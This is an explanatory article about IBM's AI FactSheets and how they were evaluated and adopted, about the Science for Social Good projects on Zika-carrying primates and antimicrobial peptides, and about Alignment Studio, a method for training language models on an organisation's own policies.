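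This is sensible advice for writing a useful document, but customers will struggle to compare two suppliers if each organisation designs its own template. Making such comparisons easier was one of the original aims. Nutrition labels help shoppers compare foods because every label lists the same things in the same way. Richards and colleagues expected standards to emerge eventually and to be useful for some purposes.

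### Did the method work?

*Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) follows a healthcare AI organisation that tried the method for three months. Its staff documented four models, including one that predicts the risk of death during a hospital stay and one that helps Medicaid fraud investigators find relevant insurance policies. The researchers held seven interviews with people who wrote the FactSheets and ten with readers, speaking to 16 people in all. Only two of the four FactSheets were complete, so the readers gave opinions only on those two.

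The writers reported spending between 6 and 24 hours each. One tried to save time by skipping the interviews with readers, and his team then had to rewrite much of the document. The writers agreed in all seven of their interviews that the method made documentation more consistent. They said in five that it had helped them identify new things to document, but in only three that it had improved their documentation practices.

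Readers rated the quality of the FactSheets highly, but seven of the ten named something missing. A regulatory specialist wanted to see the model's known risks and what the team had done about them. A business analyst could read the performance scores but didn't know how to judge them: "What's a good range? What's a bad range?" Piorkowski and colleagues suggest putting a nearly universal summary at the top and specialised detail below, which would also make it easier to compare suppliers.

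In 16 of the 17 interviews, people considered the FactSheet better than earlier documentation. The exception was a reader who already knew her model's existing documents and saw no benefit in a new one.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. All three researchers worked at IBM and had helped devise the method. There was no comparison group, and the old documentation was often scattered across many files, so any single well-organised document might have done nearly as well. The study also measured only whether people found FactSheets useful, not whether they made different decisions. Several readers said they would need fewer meetings, and a consultant planned to reuse a paragraph in a client document. This would save time, but nobody described rejecting a model, or using one more cautiously, because of what they read in a FactSheet.

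### The case for starting with voluntary disclosure

Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first. Suppliers and customers still had to work out which items to include, and the authors worried that requiring outside checks too early could stifle a young industry.

They expected market pressure to lead suppliers to publish FactSheets, an argument based on economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. If AI customers have the same problem, the supplier of a good service gains by proving its quality. Once enough suppliers publish FactSheets, the rest may feel they have to do the same, much as Energy Star labels became expected on appliances. A company that builds its service from other companies' models could also demand FactSheets from them. Outside certification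 might come later, but probably only for the highest-stakes, regulated business processes and the public sector.

Mojsilović took a similar line in a 2020 policy post with Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics. In IBM's *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, they asked governments to consider four things:

- strengthening international coordination on good practice
- bringing different groups together to agree on standards for documentation
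- recognising in regulation that developers and consumers need different information
- explaining how transparency tools can help regulators protect the public

None of these would by itself require a company to publish anything. The post also told companies that a FactSheet was not meant to disclose proprietary information about an algorithm. IBM sells AI, so it had a commercial interest in flexible rules.

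One objection to voluntary schemes is that they can delay laws. Arnold and colleagues cite Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, for the argument that industry's participation is welcome but should not stand in the way of legislation, but they give this one sentence and don't respond to it. Voluntary trials can partly answer the objection by showing legislators which questions are worth asking. But that only helps if legislators don't wait for the trials to finish, and suppliers of weak products have an incentive to prolong the discussion.

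Arnold and colleagues don't trust suppliers to choose their own metrics, yet they accept "Proprietary" as a valid answer. In their own example, a supplier of fraud detection software keeps its algorithm secret but still names the general type of algorithm and provides sample outputs with explanations. But their imaginary fingerprint company answers "Proprietary" even when asked how it monitors the service for declining performance, which a customer would need to know. A better rule would allow secrecy about a service's design but not about its test results, because secrecy about performance is harder to defend.

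### Who uses FactSheets?

IBM built the idea into watsonx.governance, a commercial product released in 2023 that collects facts about a model in a factsheet as the model moves from development into use. This makes factsheets easier to produce, but customers can choose not to share any of them with the public.

Clearer evidence of influence outside IBM comes from Sacramento County, California. Its *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, signed in March 2025, is a form for companies that supply AI to the county, and a footnote describes the template as "heavily inspired" by IBM's project. The form covers most of the same topics and adds some newer ones, such as whether the supplier obtained its training data legally and what makes the system more likely to hallucinate (state false things as fact). The county also asks whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether it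 can see the results.

So at least one public buyer asks for this information. The form doesn't show that the county has ever turned down a product because of the answers. The county's sample answers also show how easily people can fill in such a form without thinking. They are adapted from an IBM FactSheet for a model that classifies sounds, but at one point they refer to the system's "impact on transit performance", a phrase apparently left over from a different product.

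### IBM's record and everyone else's

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover topics such as training data, risks and how people use the model. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. The average was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

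IBM's score is good evidence that the company discloses a lot, but weaker evidence that FactSheets are the reason, because Wan and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on how much effort companies put into the assessment. The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is safe or fair.

The results give some support to the market argument. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do. But Amazon, which the researchers also class as business-focused, was in the middle group. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to how much each company cares about transparency, and they don't expect market forces to fix many of the gaps.

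The industry as a whole has not followed IBM's example either. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. The researchers made several indicators harder, which may explain part of the fall, but companies also became less willing to take part. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

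Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The FactSheet rule against removing results would have preserved the old figures but would not have required the company to publish figures for its next model.

### Documentation under EU law

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document the system's architecture, training data, validation and performance monitoring, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Suppliers must also give business customers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. These instructions are the closest legal equivalent to a FactSheet.

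Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have until 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The amendment also extends lighter documentation rules from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones. Separate duties for general-purpose models, including technical documentation, have applied since August 2025.

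Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the lack of finished technical standards, without which companies could not be sure how to show that they complied.

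## How was this work applied to social problems and to language models?

Mojsilović worked on humanitarian problems before she wrote about trust in AI. In 2014 she led the Ebola Open Data Jam, a community effort to find and catalogue public data on the outbreak. Her colleague Kush Varshney had volunteered with DataKind, which pairs data scientists with charities. In 2015 they founded IBM Science for Social Good, in which IBM scientists and visiting fellows did research with nonprofits and public agencies. She also co-authored Alignment Studio, which appeared in 2024 after she had left IBM. It proposes a way to train a language model to follow an organisation's own rules.

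### How the programme worked

IBM Research (2016) announced a 12-week fellowship for graduate students and a one-year fellowship for a postdoctoral researcher. Before a fellow arrived, IBM and the partner organisation had to obtain the data and agree on objectives and outcomes. In *Science for Social Good*, Mojsilović (2017) recalled that more than 300 students applied within a month. The team interviewed 150 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and ran six pilot projects, for which 36 IBM researchers volunteered. The programme launched publicly in June 2017 with 12 more projects. Futurism (2017) reported that each was tied to at least one of the United Nations' development goals.

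In an interview with Mohney in *The Dawn of the Age of Data*, the founders described how they chose projects. Varshney said they treated each partnership as joint research on an unsolved problem. Mojsilović said they looked for projects that would show people what was possible, and hoped others might pick up the proof of concept. This is a reasonable way to choose research, but it can rule out the most useful work. A food bank, for example, may need a reliable stock database more than a new algorithm, but no scientist could publish a paper about the database.

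By mid-2019, 114 scientists had worked on 28 projects with 18 NGOs, producing 47 papers and nine patents, according to BigDATAwire's *Big Data Yields Progress in Social Good* (2019). These numbers measure research output rather than how many people the projects helped, though BigDATAwire took them as a sign of impact.

The programme probably wound down in 2023, the year Mojsilović left. IBM Research's profile of Varshney lists him as founding co-director from 2015 to 2023. IBM now has a different social programme, the IBM Impact Accelerator, which has supported 29 projects in areas such as clean energy and water management.

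### Which monkeys could carry Zika?

The best-documented project concerns the Zika epidemic, which spread from Brazil to more than 30 other countries in the Americas. If the virus became established in wild monkeys, mosquitoes could keep bringing it back to people after an outbreak had ended. In *Confronting data sparsity to identify potential sources of Zika virus spillover infection among primates*, Han, Majumdar and colleagues (2019) tried to predict which species health officials should test. Barbara Han, an ecologist at the Cary Institute in New York State, led the study. Mojsilović helped conceive and design it, and IBM's researchers did most of the mathematics and coding.

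The team had very little data to learn from. It covered 33 traits, such as body mass and metabolic rate, for 364 primate species, but about a third of the species were missing data on at least one trait. Only 18 species had tested positive for any of six related mosquito-borne viruses, and only two of those, both African, were confirmed carriers of Zika.

The team first filled the gaps by predicting each missing trait from the others, repeating this to get ten complete datasets. It then trained a model on all six viruses at once, so that data on monkeys known to carry yellow fever could inform the predictions about Zika. Each species' final score was its average over the ten datasets. Six American species scored in the top tenth, with the tufted capuchin highest. None of the six had tested positive for Zika, but several live close to people, who keep some as pets or hunt them.

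The paper and the Cary Institute's *New model IDs primate species with potential to spread Zika* both give the model's accuracy as 82%, but the figure is an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.82, measured on species held back from training. This means that if you pick one known carrier and one other species at random, the model gives the carrier the higher score about 82% of the time. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a model that labeled every species uninfected would be right about 95% of the time.

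The risk scores are also easy to misread because they are percentiles. A score of 90 means that a species ranks above 90% of primates, not that it has a 90% chance of carrying Zika. At the 85th percentile, the predicted probability was only about 0.23. The model gave low scores to five of the 18 known carriers when the team withheld their carrier status, probably because so many of their trait values were guesses.

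Later fieldwork has found little sign of Zika in wild American monkeys. A review, *Sylvatic cycles of arboviruses in non-human primates*, describes capuchins and marmosets that were infected in two Brazilian cities in 2016 and 2017, probably by people. Wider surveys in Brazil found no viral RNA and few animals with antibodies. *Survey on Non-Human Primates and Mosquitoes Does not Provide Evidences of Spillover/Spillback* (de Abreu, Ferreira-de-Brito and colleagues, 2020) found no evidence that the virus was passing between people and wild primates in southeast Brazil. *Lack of serological and molecular evidences of Zika virus circulation* reports no active infection in 100 primates from three states.

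These results leave the model's ranking unconfirmed, but they don't refute the model, because it predicts which species could carry Zika, not which ones do. A fair test would compare infection rates in high-scoring and low-scoring species where the virus is circulating. Some optimism is reasonable because Han had earlier used traits to predict which bats could carry viruses like Ebola, and independent field surveys later supported those predictions.

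### Designing antimicrobial molecules

Mojsilović also worked on a search for new antibiotics. It is unclear whether this was formally part of Science for Social Good, but it had a similar aim and a more concrete result. *Accelerating Antimicrobial Discovery with Controllable Deep Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics* (Das, Sercu and colleagues, 2020) describes the search for short peptides (chains of amino acids) that kill many kinds of bacteria without poisoning the patient.

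As with Zika, the team had few examples of what it was looking for, so it used related data. Scientists had labelled about 9,000 peptides as antimicrobial, but knew of about 1.7 million peptides in all. The team trained a neural network on short peptides of every kind. One half of the network turned each peptide into a point in a mathematical space, and the other half turned points back into peptides. A classifier then picked out points likely to correspond to antimicrobial peptides, and the network decoded them into about 90,000 new candidates. More classifiers and physical simulations screened these for potency and toxicity.

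The team made and tested 20 peptides. Two were potent against a range of bacteria, including a multidrug-resistant strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. These two showed low toxicity in the laboratory and, VentureBeat (2021) reported, in mice. *E. coli* developed resistance to them less readily than to imipenem, an existing antibiotic. The work took 48 days.

Two successes in 20 is a good result for such a small batch. But it isn't comparable with the paper's figure of under 1% for new drugs, which is the share that reach the market, because these two had passed only early tests.

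### Why projects remain demonstrations

Varshney and Mojsilović (2019), the founders of Science for Social Good, wrote in *Open Platforms for Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* that arguably no project in their field had yet had "a truly measurable and lasting impact". They meant the whole movement, including competitions, weekend volunteering and fellowships like their own.

They thought the main problem was building each solution from scratch. A custom system takes a lot of time, which neither charities nor data scientists have. The next project involves a different charity, so the team can reuse little of the work, and the fellows or volunteers have often moved on. The charity must then install, monitor and maintain the software itself, which even the best organisations struggle to do.

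Their answer was open platforms. An AI company would build the common functions once and keep improving them, and each charity would adapt them to its own data. They described three groups of organisations with similar needs:

| Common need | Examples |
|---|---|
| Making sense of reports | ACAPS summarises news of humanitarian crises; the UN Development Programme matches national plans to development goals |
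| Guiding vulnerable people | CityLink Center helps clients in Cincinnati out of poverty; Neighborhood Trust warns low-wage workers when they may go into debt |
| Allocating help or money fairly | Mobile lenders in East Africa approve small loans; GiveDirectly chooses villages for cash transfers |

Varshney and Mojsilović wanted the platforms to be open so that volunteers could add features and charities would pay less. Charities would help design the platforms, and foundations would bring the charities together and pay for shared tools as well as individual programmes. They had one encouraging precedent from January 2019, when the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth announced money for DataKind to move from single projects to platforms.

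The diagnosis is convincing, but a platform would solve only part of the problem. GiveDirectly's project, which Varshney worked on as a DataKind volunteer, estimated poverty from satellite images by comparing the numbers of thatched and metal roofs. A later check found that the estimates were biased because the system had counted buildings other than families' main houses. A platform that counted roofs would have spread this mistake to every charity that used it, until someone with local knowledge noticed. AI Fairness 360 is also open and reusable, yet practitioners often misuse it.

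A platform also needs money for upkeep. Mojsilović told Mohney that making an algorithm may not cost much, but that running, scaling and supporting it takes "massive investments", and that she didn't think anyone had fully worked out the right business model. General-purpose language models have since made some of the proposal unnecessary, because they can sort reports and extract names and dates without a special platform, though somebody still has to check the output and keep the system running.

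### Who benefits?

Critics often say that corporate "AI for good" helps the company more than the people it is meant to serve. Hanna and Dhar (2019), writing about AI in general and not IBM, argued that AI should deliver value directly to those most in need "rather than fattening corporate profits".

IBM gained patents, papers, favourable publicity and access to hundreds of student applicants. Varshney said IBM would use what it learned from the Zika study "in many different application areas". One of the programme's five focus areas for 2019 was the Trustworthy AI Pentathlon, research on making models accurate, fair, explainable and robust. This research may be valuable, but it is close to what IBM sells, and it is odd to group it with cancer treatment and poverty.

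A company can benefit from a project that also helps people, so none of this shows that the programme was insincere. The more serious problem is the lack of evidence that partners kept using the results. The work with Neighborhood Trust, among the more promising cases, began by 2018 and won a Data4Good Award in 2022, according to the CV of Varshney (2026). But an award doesn't measure how many workers avoided debt. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey of the field, warned that the field would fail to deliver on its promise without measurable impact in the short to medium term. Future programmes should agree with each partner on a measure of benefit at the start and check it a year after the researchers leave.

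### Training a model on an organisation's rules

Alignment is the further training that makes a language model behave as its developers want. Providers usually concentrate on widely recognised harms, such as hate speech. Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Alignment Studio* that this leaves out rules that matter only in particular settings. For example, a bank might not want its chatbot to mention competitors, and a medical application shouldn't treat the names of body parts as profanity.

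Alignment Studio uses three components to train a model to follow a written policy. Framers turn the policy into training and test data. Instructors train the model on the data. Auditors test whether the model learned the rules, and their findings feed into the next round. The example is a chatbot for IBM employees that must follow the company's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document with 306 enforceable policies. Training a model on the document alone would teach it the vocabulary but not how to apply the rules.

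One policy makes employees responsible for protecting IBM's confidential information. Framers write short scenarios that comply with the rule, break it or can't be judged without more information. In one that complies, a friend asks Asha about a confidential deal and she politely declines to answer. The team then used other language models to generate 100,000 examples of questions and other tasks based on the guidelines. About 76,000 were left for training after the team removed malformed ones and set some aside for tests. Framers can also use an ontology, a structured map of concepts and their relationships, to fill in what the policy leaves out. To apply a rule against working for a competitor, for instance, a model needs information about which companies are competitors.

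Instructors can train the model to imitate good answers. They can also train a separate reward model for each value to score how well an answer respects it. When values conflict, instructors can give them different weights.

Auditors then put the same questions to the trained model and to one that was not trained on the rules. If only the trained model follows the rules, the training has worked. If both do, the question was too easy. If neither does, the trained model needs more or better data. If the other model gives the better answer, the training data may be poor or the rules may conflict.

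To test the confidentiality rule, the team asked the models what inside information about IBM's new venture fund an employee could send to a brother with an AI startup. The untrained model defined inside information but did not answer the question. The trained model answered "None", said the ban included family members, and suggested consulting IBM's lawyers.

This question is a good test because it rests on the false premise that some inside information is fine to share. Both models could also look up relevant passages, so the difference probably came from the training. Another example, about how an employee should divide time between IBM and volunteering on open-source software, is less persuasive. The untrained model's answer was a warning not to let the volunteering affect work, while the trained model's was just to consult and follow IBM's open-source guidelines. Achintalwar and colleagues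 prefer the trained model's answer, but many employees would find neither very helpful.

The demonstration gives only a few such examples and no score across the 306 policies. It used only training by imitation, so it didn't test the method for weighing conflicting values. It also lacks an important comparison with putting the whole document in the prompt. The guidelines are about 11,500 words long, which fits easily into a current model's prompt, and this would be cheaper than retraining whenever a rule changes.

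*ABC Align* (2024) reports good results both from training open models and from giving closed models instructions and examples in the prompt. These results suggest that developers can also do this kind of further alignment with closed models, whereas Achintalwar and colleagues thought it was possible only with open ones.

### Who decides which rules count?

Achintalwar and colleagues say their values are not universal and that they shouldn't impose them on other communities. They present Alignment Studio as a way to take power from model providers and give communities a say. The uses they list include complying with a Chinese law that requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and they acknowledge that they may not agree with every use.

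In practice, whoever writes the policy holds the power. Alignment Studio starts from a document that an organisation has already discussed and adopted, and nothing in the process checks whether the people subject to it had a say. In the demonstration, the company wrote the rules and its employees would use the chatbot. Suppose an employee asks whether she may tell a regulator about a dangerous product. The company may want to stress confidentiality, while she and the public need the chatbot to explain her right to report it. Explicit weights would at least let an auditor see which value the company had put first, but they wouldn't make the choice legitimate. *ABC Align* also lists defining "who the alignment is for" as one of the basic challenges.

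A company can reasonably decide its own travel policy. But when a rule affects users' rights or people outside the organisation, those affected should have a way to challenge it. Varshney has acknowledged that the question is open. In an IBM profile (2024), he asked how to empower communities to express their values in AI systems, and said that knowledge of those values is found in folklore and fables as well as in laws.

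His group has continued this work. Varshney's CV lists *Scopes of Alignment* and *Contextual Value Alignment* in 2025, along with Granite Guardian, a family of models for safeguarding other language models. In July 2026 the group presented AI Steerability 360, a toolkit for steering language models, named like the earlier fairness and explainability toolkits. Mojsilović is not an author of any of these four papers.
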